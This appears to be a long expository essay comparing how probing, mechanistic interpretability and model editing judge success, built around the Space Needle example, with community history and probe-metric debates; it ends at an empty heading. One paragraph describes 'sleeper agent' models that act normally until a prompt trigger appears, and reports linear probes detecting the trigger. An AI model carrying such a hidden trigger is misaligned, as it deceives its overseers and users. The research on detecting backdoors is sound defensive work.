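# How probing, mechanistic interpretability and model editing came to measure success differently

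## One fact studied in three ways

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. Its developers write the training procedure, but training sets the network's billions of internal numbers. Nobody labels these numbers, so anyone who wants to know what they do has to study the finished network. Three groups of researchers do this. Probing researchers study what information can be read out of a network's internal states. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study which parts of the network carry out a computation, and how. Model editing researchers study whether they can change one piece of what a network has learned without retraining the whole network.

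A single sentence is enough to show how the three fields differ. A reasonably good language model correctly completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses this prompt. The paper mainly studies GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion adjustable numbers, which gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the run shown.

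### How the model gets to "Seattle"

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le", so the prompt has nine tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the nine lists through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. Each layer computes an update for each token and adds it to that token's list. The numbers a layer computes while processing an input are called its activations. With nine tokens and 28 layers, this prompt produces 252 lists of activations, not counting intermediate results inside the layers.

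Each layer contains two sorts of machinery. Attention heads, several of which work side by side in a layer, move information between positions: a head computes how strongly a given position should draw on each earlier one and copies information across accordingly. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms whatever is there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the activation at position *i* and layer *l* as a plain sum:

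$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l-1)}$ is the activation from the layer below, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds.

Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. At "Space" the model has not yet processed "Needle", so "le" is the first position where the full name of the tower is available. The prediction comes from the last position, "of", so the identity of the tower, or its city, has to be carried there from "le". Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the tower at "le", and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe a similar division of labour in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, though they write only that MLPs "often" retrieve the facts.

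Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how each layer turns its inputs into activations. They stay the same from prompt to prompt, while activations are computed for each prompt and discarded when the run ends. Researchers can change either to see how the output changes, which is called an intervention. Changing an activation affects only that run, but changing a weight affects every run from then on.

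### Probing: can the city be predicted from an activation?

A probing study of this fact would start with a few hundred landmarks. The researcher puts each landmark's name into the same sentence, runs the model on it, saves the activation at the last token of the name in some middle layer, and labels that activation with the right city. The researcher then trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the city from the activation, using some of the landmarks for training and the rest for testing. If the probe predicts "Seattle" for the Space Needle and is mostly right about the other landmarks it wasn't trained on, the city is decodable at that layer.

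Success here means high accuracy on the held-out landmarks, but we need a baseline to judge whether a score is high. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, illustrates this with a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8. One baseline is a rule that always guesses the most common city. A stricter one is the same probe trained on a copy of the network with randomized weights. Several studies that Belinkov reviews found that probes can extract a good deal of information even from random networks. This is plausible because a random network still preserves some information about its input tokens.

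Even if the probe beats both comparisons, the researcher still doesn't know whether the model uses the information the probe found. The probe learns in a separate step after the model's own training, and as Belinkov points out, that step no longer involves the task the model was built for. An activation can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe might decode the tower's city perfectly at "le" in layer 10 even though the answer "Seattle" reaches the output by some other route. A low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or may be in a form too complicated for that probe.

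### Mechanistic interpretability: which components produce the answer?

To find out what the answer depends on, somebody has to interfere with the computation. The standard tool is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the Colosseum and the Louvre, and their recipe carries over easily:

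1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in the city of" and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Space Needle prompt, but at one chosen place, say the output of a single MLP at the last token of the landmark's name, overwrite the activation with the one saved from the Louvre run.
3. Let the rest of the computation proceed normally and see how far the output has moved from "Seattle" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers, positions and components.

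Places where the swap changes the output carry information about which landmark the sentence names. Both prompts are in English, concern a landmark and need a city to complete them, so the experiment can't reveal components that deal only with those shared features. Heimersheim and Nanda list other pairings that would reveal them. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model handles language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" shows where it selects which attribute to recall.

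The direction of the swap also matters. Copying Louvre activations into the Space Needle run shows which activations are necessary for "Seattle", while copying Space Needle activations into the Louvre run shows which are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, disrupting one changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both. The sufficiency test misses both when the answer requires them together, because restoring only one has no effect. Researchers have found roughly the first case in real models, where a "backup" attention head compensates after another head is disabled. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect.

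Full success would mean finding a short list of components (a circuit) that accounts for "Seattle" and explaining what each one contributes. Most work achieves only part of this. A patching result holds only for the prompts used to produce it, and finding an important component does not explain what it does. Barez and colleagues warn that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that several distinct features of a network can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which, if any, is the real cause.

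### Model editing: can the model be made to answer "Paris"?

Patching makes the model output "Paris" for one run. Model editing aims to make the change last, so it has to alter the weights. Meng and colleagues did this for the Space Needle with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats one weight matrix inside one MLP as a lookup table. The key is an activation pattern that represents the Space Needle, and the entry under that key is a pattern that leads later layers to output a city. ROME computes a new entry that leads to "Paris" and writes it into the matrix, changing the other entries as little as possible.

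Researchers who edit models judge an edit by whether the model answers "Paris" to both the original prompt and a reworded one, and whether the edit leaves unrelated knowledge unchanged. For example, the model should still place Pike Place Market in Seattle. Without that last requirement, an edit that made the model answer "Paris" to everything would pass.

Meng and colleagues presented ROME both as a repair tool and as a test of their account of where the model stores facts. A successful edit doesn't confirm that account, because an editor can make a model answer "Paris" without having found whatever used to produce "Seattle". Hase and colleagues later reported that the success of an edit was essentially unrelated to where tracing had located the fact. A good score also doesn't show how far the change extends, since a model that answers "Paris" to every rewording of the prompt may still not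 place the tower in France.

### Scores and what they stand in for

Each of these experiments produces a number, and the metric is the rule for calculating it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a metric as a way of counting success and failure on individual outputs and summarizing the counts over a dataset. In the patching experiment, a researcher could record the change in the probability of "Seattle", or the gap between the model's raw scores for "Seattle" and "Paris". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that varying the metric, or the way of corrupting the prompt, can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

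A benchmark combines a metric with one or more datasets that are supposed to represent a task. The 2021 definition also requires that the combination be "picked up by a community of researchers" as a shared framework for comparing methods, and a review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), keeps that condition in slightly different words. Two groups that have adopted different benchmarks can therefore both report steady progress but have no way to compare it.

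A result can look very different depending on its baseline, the score it has to beat. On a standard set of question-answering edits, Meng and colleagues report that ROME made GPT-2 XL give the desired answer 99.8% of the time. The unedited model already gave that answer in 22.2% of cases, and ordinary fine-tuning, which just continues training on the new statement, reached 99.6%. On this measure alone, ROME, the more elaborate method, beat fine-tuning by only 0.2 percentage points.

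Ground truth is the known correct answer used to check a method. It is easy to find for the model's output, since anyone can look up where the Space Needle is. It is usually unavailable for the model's internals, because training adjusts all the weights together to improve prediction and leaves no record of which weights do what. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that this often makes it hard to tell a faithful explanation of a component from a merely plausible one.

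Researchers can get around the problem by building a network whose workings they know in advance. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that compiles a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that nearly all language models use. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 such programs and their compiled networks as a test set for interpretability methods. According to *InterpBench* (2024), most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, unlike those in trained networks, so a method could do well on them and badly on an ordinary model. *InterpBench* supplies networks that implement a known circuit but have weights and activations resembling those of naturally trained ones. These networks make a better test, but they are still built for the purpose. When a model has learned a fact from ordinary text, such as which city the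 Space Needle is in, researchers have no known mechanism to check a method's results against.

Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth at all. They describe papers that disagreed even over small networks trained to do group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic that people understand thoroughly. One team explained the algorithm that the networks had learned, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that included both.

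Without ground truth, researchers cannot directly measure the quantity they care about, so they use a proxy metric, a score that stands in for it. A probe's accuracy can stand in for what the model represents, the effect of a patch for what a component does, and an edit score for what the model stores after the edit. Using a proxy is not wrong in itself, but a method may improve the proxy without changing the real quantity.

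### The questions underneath

Behind the different experiments lie questions that all three groups have reason to care about. What does the model represent? Does it use what it represents? Where in the network does it do so, and how? For the example these become: does any activation carry the information that the tower is in Seattle, does the answer depend on that information, and which components turn the name into the city, by what steps? Belinkov raises the question of use on behalf of probing. Meng and colleagues open a paper on editing by asking where a language model stores its facts. (Belinkov is one of that paper's authors, so the groups are hardly strangers to one another.)

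The measures, though, may have drifted away from these questions. Probing may have come to measure how well a property can be decoded, mechanistic interpretability how well a selected part of the network reproduces the behaviour of the whole, and editing whether the output changed as requested. Barez and colleagues see something similar within mechanistic interpretability. They find that different methods use "incompatible metrics" even when the methods could be used for the same purpose.

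The suspicion can be tested by checking whether a good score on one community's measure reliably predicts the answer to a shared question, or how a method will do on another community's measure. If it predicts either, using different measures is a sensible division of labour. If it predicts neither, the differences are a problem for anyone who takes such a score as evidence of understanding.

A measure can also be sufficient for its purpose. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%. The researchers wanted to detect triggered inputs, so it doesn't matter whether the model uses the signal the probe picks up, as long as that signal keeps appearing with the trigger.

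## How the three communities formed

Probing developed within natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, and soon had its own academic workshops and conference track. Mechanistic interpretability began at a company, with research on image models, and spread mostly through blogs and forums. Model editing is less clearly a separate community, because it has its own surveys and tutorials but shares conferences and some authors with the other two.

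### Probing in NLP

Researchers were looking inside neural networks long before large language models, and Barez and colleagues trace this work back to the 1980s. In an early example from 1991, Jeffrey Elman followed the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Probing became popular between about 2015 and 2018, when a series of papers trained classifiers to predict syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations.

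The fullest history of what came next is *Mechanistic?* by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), who had themselves published on NLP interpretability. They write that many people doing this work had struggled to find an audience. That changed in 2018 with BlackboxNLP, a workshop at EMNLP, one of the two main NLP conferences. Its organizers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), report 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*. In 2020 the other main conference, ACL, added a track called "Interpretability and Analysis", so probing papers no longer had to be presented as papers about translation or parsing.

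Probing was only one of the methods presented in 2018. Other participants changed a model's input and observed the effect on its performance, redesigned networks to make them easier to explain, or tested them on artificial languages. Saphra and Wiegreffe also include work on attention patterns and single neurons, some of it backed by interventions. Probing therefore came out of a general NLP interpretability community, some of whose members were already asking causal questions.

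BlackboxNLP has run every year since. The ninth edition is scheduled for October 2026 in Budapest, again with EMNLP (BlackboxNLP, 2026). All eight organizers work or study at universities, including Belinkov, who wrote the survey of probing classifiers.

### Mechanistic interpretability, from image models to forums

In March 2020 a group at OpenAI began publishing the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. The group studied networks that classify images and tried to explain what individual neurons do by following the weights between them. Chris Olah, who started the series, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability".

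Olah wanted to set this work apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision. These methods were the usual approach to interpretability in computer vision, but researchers were growing sceptical of them. Vision also dominated machine learning at the time. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, referred to the main vision conference as to any ACL conference. Studying a network's inner workings was a departure for this audience, although NLP researchers had been doing it for years.

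The Circuits thread ended in April 2021. Some of its contributors moved to Anthropic, a new AI company, and started a successor series about transformer language models. The first instalment compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code, and later definitions have kept the comparison. An early success was the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they locate the "B" that followed an earlier "A" and help predict "B" as the next letter.

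Until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs or on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about advanced AI. Researchers also talked on Discord and Slack servers and at invitation-only workshops. Many had come from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they believed that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them better would reduce the danger. Some argued against publishing at all, since findings might help others build more capable models, while others wanted more contact with academics.

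According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers may have assumed that NLP researchers stayed off the forums for lack of interest, but many NLP researchers didn't know that a second community was growing there.

Since 2021 the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has been an important entry point to mechanistic interpretability for people without a machine learning background. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have given millions of dollars in grants for this research. Saphra and Wiegreffe name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. They also mention student societies at elite universities that discuss existential risk and interpretability over free meals. They give no total for the grants and no matching figure for NLP interpretability, so their account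 doesn't show how much the money influenced the field.

Sharkey and colleagues describe the field as highly influenced by private research teams, and Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that whatever Anthropic publishes often becomes the next popular topic. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Anthropic's promising results with it in 2023 led to many follow-up papers.

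Free software and teaching materials made it easier to start working in mechanistic interpretability. TransformerLens, a package by Nanda and Bloom, lets users record and change a language model's activations, and ARENA offers coding exercises in the standard techniques. The organizers of the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a major machine learning conference credited such materials with much of the field's rapid growth.

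ICML (2024) hosted that workshop in Vienna in July 2024, and the organizers accepted 93 papers. One of the organizers, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, called it "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field" in his Alignment Forum announcement, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024). A second workshop followed in 2025 at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. It drew more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The third was one of 44 workshops that ICML (2026) chose from 247 proposals for its 2026 conference in Seoul.

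The number of main-conference papers on mechanistic interpretability also grew. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) sorted the papers of five large conferences by topic, using labels drawn from titles and keywords. They counted 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The 2025 papers were still only about 0.5% of the 19,800 accepted that year.

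Counts like these are rough. They miss people who do mechanistic work without using the name, and they miss work on blogs and forums, which research databases don't index. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report both problems with their own database search in *Unboxing the Black Box*. Counts can also be too high, because they rise when NLP researchers start calling their usual work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many had done this by 2024.

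### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which people use the word:

1. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it gets from input to output.
2. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
3. In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces.
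4. In the broad cultural sense, it is all interpretability research, especially on language models.

A probe that predicts "Seattle" from an activation is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow technical sense, because the researcher never intervenes on the model. Patching activations from the Louvre prompt into the Space Needle prompt is an intervention, so it can support a claim in the narrow technical sense. Classifying either experiment in the narrow cultural sense requires knowing who ran it. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher whom Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, suspected that the distinction was mainly one of "the authors' social network".

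Some researchers want an even stricter technical standard, which requires a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Induction heads would fail it because they account for only one step. They don't explain how the model recognizes "ABABA" as a repeating pattern or how it turns the heads' output into a prediction.

The clearest example of the cultural sense comes from Nanda's 2022 guide to the field. Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct", with its own culture and "research taste". He counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues, but he did not count ROME itself, the editing method in the same paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe find this incongruous, since ROME relies on activation patching. They also correct the credit, noting that two teams, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus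 Geiger, had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Belinkov was on Vig's team, so one of the standard tools of mechanistic interpretability came partly from a probing researcher.

Nanda's division is easier to defend than they allow. Patching is a way to find out how a model produces an answer, and ROME is a way to change the answer, so a person could reasonably put them in different fields even when one paper contains both. But that separates the fields by the researcher's goal, which a definition based on technique doesn't capture.

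### Is model editing a third community?

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities, and their history mentions model editing only in connection with ROME. Determining whether editing researchers form a third community requires other evidence.

The early papers on model editing appeared at several venues. Anton Sinitsin and colleagues set out the problem in 2020 in *Editable Neural Networks*, with experiments on image classification and machine translation. Nicola De Cao, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov applied the idea to facts in language models in a 2021 EMNLP paper. Eric Mitchell and colleagues presented *Fast Model Editing at Scale* in 2022 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and ROME appeared at NeurIPS the same year. None of these venues is devoted to editing the way BlackboxNLP is devoted to NLP interpretability.

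Some model-editing researchers also worked on interpretability. De Cao and Titov published a paper on interventions in language models at BlackboxNLP in 2022. Christopher Manning, a co-author of *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, had earlier helped design a well-known probe for sentence structure.

Editing looks more like a separate field from 2023 on. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) surveyed its methods, metrics, datasets and applications. Zhang, Yao and Deng gave a tutorial, *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), at an NLP conference in Bali that November, and another in 2024. Ningyu Zhang and Yunzhi Yao, of Zhejiang University in China, also led *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), with partners in Singapore, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at the Chinese companies Ant Group and Alibaba. Their group maintains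 the editing toolkit EasyEdit. The *Comprehensive Study* presents editing as a practical way to update models that have gone out of date, since retraining them is expensive. People who need to update a model have less reason to care how it stored the old fact than Meng and colleagues did.

Institutions devoted to model editing are harder to find. Of the 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) accepted for December 2026, several have "interpretability" in their titles and none has "editing", though titles at a single conference are weak evidence. The closest thing to a regular venue for editing may be the Knowledgeable Foundation Model workshop (*Towards Knowledgeable Foundation Models*), which first met at ACL in 2024. Its programme covers how to update models' knowledge, but also how models acquire it and how to probe for it.

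Other researchers tend to classify editing as part of interpretability. Barez and colleagues treat it as one of the safety applications of mechanistic interpretability. In their call for papers, the organizers of the 2024 ICML workshop cited work by Meng and colleagues as an example of using mechanistic techniques to edit models, and asked for ways to reduce the side effects. One of the organizers was Nanda, whose guide had left ROME out two years earlier.

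There is little evidence that model editing researchers form a third community. Editing has its own literature, a toolkit and an active group in Zhejiang that has done much to organize the subject, but there is little sign of separate funders, a separate training route or a long-running workshop. Its researchers are a group mainly because they work on the same problem and compare methods with the same tests. That may be enough to produce a distinctive way of measuring success, but they are much less closely connected than the early mechanistic researchers were.

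### Complaints about rediscovery

Once mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences in 2023, NLP researchers complained in public that the mechanistic researchers' papers presented old ideas as new. Belinkov wrote that a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Andreas wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Others wrote that particular results were not new.

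Saphra and Wiegreffe sympathize with these remarks, which they collected mostly from social media, but they also give specific parallels. NLP researchers had been studying sparse encodings of language since at least 2018, well before sparse autoencoders became popular. The logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into predictions of the next word, resembles earlier probes and has drawn some of the same criticism, that its causal explanation is largely incomplete. Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, derive partly from the arithmetic people did with word vectors a decade earlier. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could easily miss the earlier work.

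According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's account of the dispute relies on Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it isn't independent confirmation. The reply is partly supported by the study of induction heads, which explained how pairs of attention heads work together, while earlier work had described what individual heads do. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this excited NLP researchers too.

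They assign a paper to a community by its lead authors' background and networks, not by its method. This is sensible for studying who talks to whom, but it means that finding similar methods in both communities can't count as evidence against the division.

### Signs of rapprochement

The communities were separate partly for practical reasons. ACL's rules on preprints (papers posted online before review) discouraged researchers who were used to sharing results immediately from submitting, though ACL has since lifted that restriction. In 2023, BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the divide. Nanda, a panelist, conceded that mechanistic researchers had engaged with general machine learning conferences but not with specialized NLP venues. The separation was not total even then, since the same workshop published a paper by Nanda and colleagues on linear representations.

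Mechanistic interpretability workshops also involved NLP researchers and were open to work on probing. The ICML workshop in 2024 had Saphra on its panel and Mor Geva, an NLP researcher, among its organizers. Its call for papers still described "relatively disparate circles", but these were industry and academia, which used slightly different notation and terms. The call for the NeurIPS workshop a year later, Neel Nanda's *Call for Papers Open!* (2025), invited any work that helps researchers use a network's internal states to understand it, which clearly includes probing. NEMI (2026), a regional mechanistic workshop in Boston, lists probe-based analysis among its topics.

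By 2026, NLP researchers were citing the forums. BlackboxNLP (2026) ran a challenge to recheck published interpretability results, and two of the seven references in the announcement are LessWrong posts. Barez, Saphra, Geva and colleagues write that scattered communities "increasingly converged" under the mechanistic label. But groups can share a label and panels without adopting one another's tests. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe still saw differences in interests and preferred venues among the groups sharing the name.

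### Who cites interpretability research

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested the common criticism that interpretability research has little effect on the rest of NLP. Their paper, *From Insights to Actions*, has the best numbers on how isolated interpretability is. They started with the papers published at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023 and added every paper that cited them or that they cited, which gave 185,384 papers linked by 786,376 citations. They sorted the conference papers by official submission track, after merging the tracks into a consistent set, and trained a classifier to predict the track of the other papers from their titles and abstracts. In two tests of recognizing interpretability papers, the classifier was right 78.1% and 87.8% of the time.

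Interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period. The rise may be somewhat inflated, because Mosbach and colleagues included a broad EMNLP 2023 track on language modelling and the analysis of language models. Interpretability papers were also well cited. A randomly chosen one from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more often than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from that year.

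Mosbach and colleagues found that most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the interpretability track, as was also typical of other tracks. This suggests that interpretability researchers are not the only ones who read interpretability research. However, 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to Semantic Scholar's citation labels. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that interpretability findings probably did not drive the best-known models and datasets.

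They combined this with a survey, open from March to June 2024, which received 138 responses, 41.3% of them from PhD students. Most respondents (61%) did not work on interpretability, and 60% of that group said it had given them research ideas. Of the 138, 133 considered interpretability work important. Most agreed that without it NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years, but not that progress would have been impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. The survey was voluntary and the researchers advertised it partly through their own networks, so people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer.

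Among respondents who said what was missing from the field, a quarter mentioned a lack of big-picture, unified understanding. A tenth mentioned a lack of agreement on reliable methods, which leaves it unclear how to evaluate the work.

So NLP interpretability was not isolated from the rest of NLP. The study can't show whether probing, mechanistic interpretability and model editing were isolated from one another, because it puts all interpretability work in one category. If a circuits paper cites a probing paper and the classifier labels both correctly, the citation counts as internal to the track. The starting set also leaves out BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences, and the forums and company blogs where much mechanistic work appeared. Testing the complaint about rediscovery would require sorting papers and posts by community and counting how often each community cites the others.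 Those counts would show only who had read whom, not whether they measured success the same way, since a researcher can cite a probing paper for its findings and still judge a circuit by a different score.

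## How probing scored what it could read

Probing researchers started with the usual score for a classifier, its accuracy on examples it hasn't seen. By 2020 several of them had shown that a probe could be highly accurate even on a network that had learned nothing about language, and they disagreed about what to measure instead. Others argued that even a perfect score for how well a probe can read information wouldn't show whether the model uses that information.

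### Training a probe

The usual test case was part-of-speech tagging, or labelling each word in a sentence as a singular noun, a past-tense verb, an adjective and so on. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text in which annotators gave every word one of 45 tags. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take a word's context into account. As in the landmark example, they froze the model's weights, ran 39,832 training sentences through it, and saved the activation $h_i$ of each word at one layer. They then trained a classifier to predict each word's tag from that activation alone and tested it on new sentences.

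The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

$$P(\text{tag} \mid h_i) = \text{softmax}(A h_i + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row of weights per tag. A tag's score is its row multiplied by the activation, plus its constant from $b$, and softmax turns the 45 scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to make the correct tags more probable. An MLP probe adds a hidden layer, $\text{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h_i))$, where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe combine features in ways that a linear probe can't.

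A probe's accuracy is the share of tags it gets right on new sentences. Measuring it takes little work beyond training the probe, and researchers can compare it across layers and models. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who brought linear probes to computer vision, likened them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The analogy assumes that a probe's accuracy depends on the network and hardly at all on the probe itself.

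### High scores from untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared what networks learn from different training tasks. They trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, on translation, language modelling and two other tasks. Then they probed for parts of speech and for supertags, 1,327 finer categories that nearly determine how a sentence parses. As a baseline, they also probed an untrained LSTM with random weights.

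The best trained model beat the untrained one by only 3 percentage points on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. An untrained network has learned no grammar, so most of the accuracy had to come from somewhere else. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe, given plenty of labelled examples, could work out from a random network's activations which words surround a position and memorize the tags that go with them.

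They had two pieces of evidence for this. When they trained the probes on 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network did worse than every trained one, and even worse than a rule that gives each word its most common tag. When they probed for the identity of a neighbouring word instead of a tag, the untrained network did better than all the trained ones.

The gap in probe accuracy between a trained and an untrained network depended on how many examples the researcher gave the probe, which has nothing to do with either network. This counts against using accuracy to measure what a model has learned. Hewitt and Liang later observed that if an activation preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

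### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can memorize and subtracting that from its score. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how common the tags are in real text, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "ran" was assigned "adjective", it was labeled an adjective in every sentence.

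The labels in such a control task are arbitrary, so knowing grammar doesn't help with them. They are also consistent, so a probe that identifies the word and remembers its tag will be right on new sentences too. Words that never occurred in training set the upper limit. The score is then a difference:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

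These are the results for part-of-speech probes on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP has the highest accuracy of the three by a tenth of a point, but it learned a meaningless assignment of tags almost as well as the real one, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed accuracy on the real task and lowered it by 12 points on the control task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular precaution at the time, but it did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large MLP did better on the control labels (93.0%) than on the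 real ones (92.3%).

Selectivity could also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but the second layer was more selective, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identities are easier to read from the first layer, which would give a probe there an advantage unrelated to grammar. They also tested an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors. With the MLP probe, the second layer had a selectivity of 8.8 and the untrained network 1.6, though their accuracies were nearly equal, at 97.0% and 97.1%. Someone who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

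### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs baselines but rejected the control task as one. A control task gives each word exactly one label, which removes the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The ideal solution is therefore a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to do that, since a good part of knowing a language is remembering its words.

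They had a more basic objection too. If the aim of probing is to find out how much an activation tells us about a tag, there is already a quantity for that, the mutual information between the tag $T$ and the activation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but a probe's average loss on new examples, $H_q(T \mid R)$, can't be smaller than it in expectation. So a probe gives a lower bound:

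$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

The better the probe predicts, the closer the bound is to the true value. On this view, a probe that finds the structure is no different from one that learns the task, and researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

Pimentel and colleagues also pointed out that, by the same mathematics, a model's activations for a sentence, taken together, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, provided no two sentences produce identical activations. The model computes its activations from the sentence, so it can't add information about the tags, and if every sentence produces different activations, it doesn't lose any. The same would be true of an untrained network, so a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about the model.

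Their experiments showed that real probes fall short of perfect ones. They probed BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in hidden words, in 11 languages and compared it with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText's vectors to 0.39, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish its gain was −4.2%, which should be impossible in theory, because an activation that reflects both the word and its context can't be less informative than the word alone. The gain was negative because the probes hadn't learned enough from the available data.

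The argument against selectivity is sound if the question is how much information is present, but that question is nearly trivial. Hewitt and Liang's position is easier to defend if they cared about whether the model encodes the information in a form that is easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this reading and asked for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but did not offer one.

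### Counting the bits

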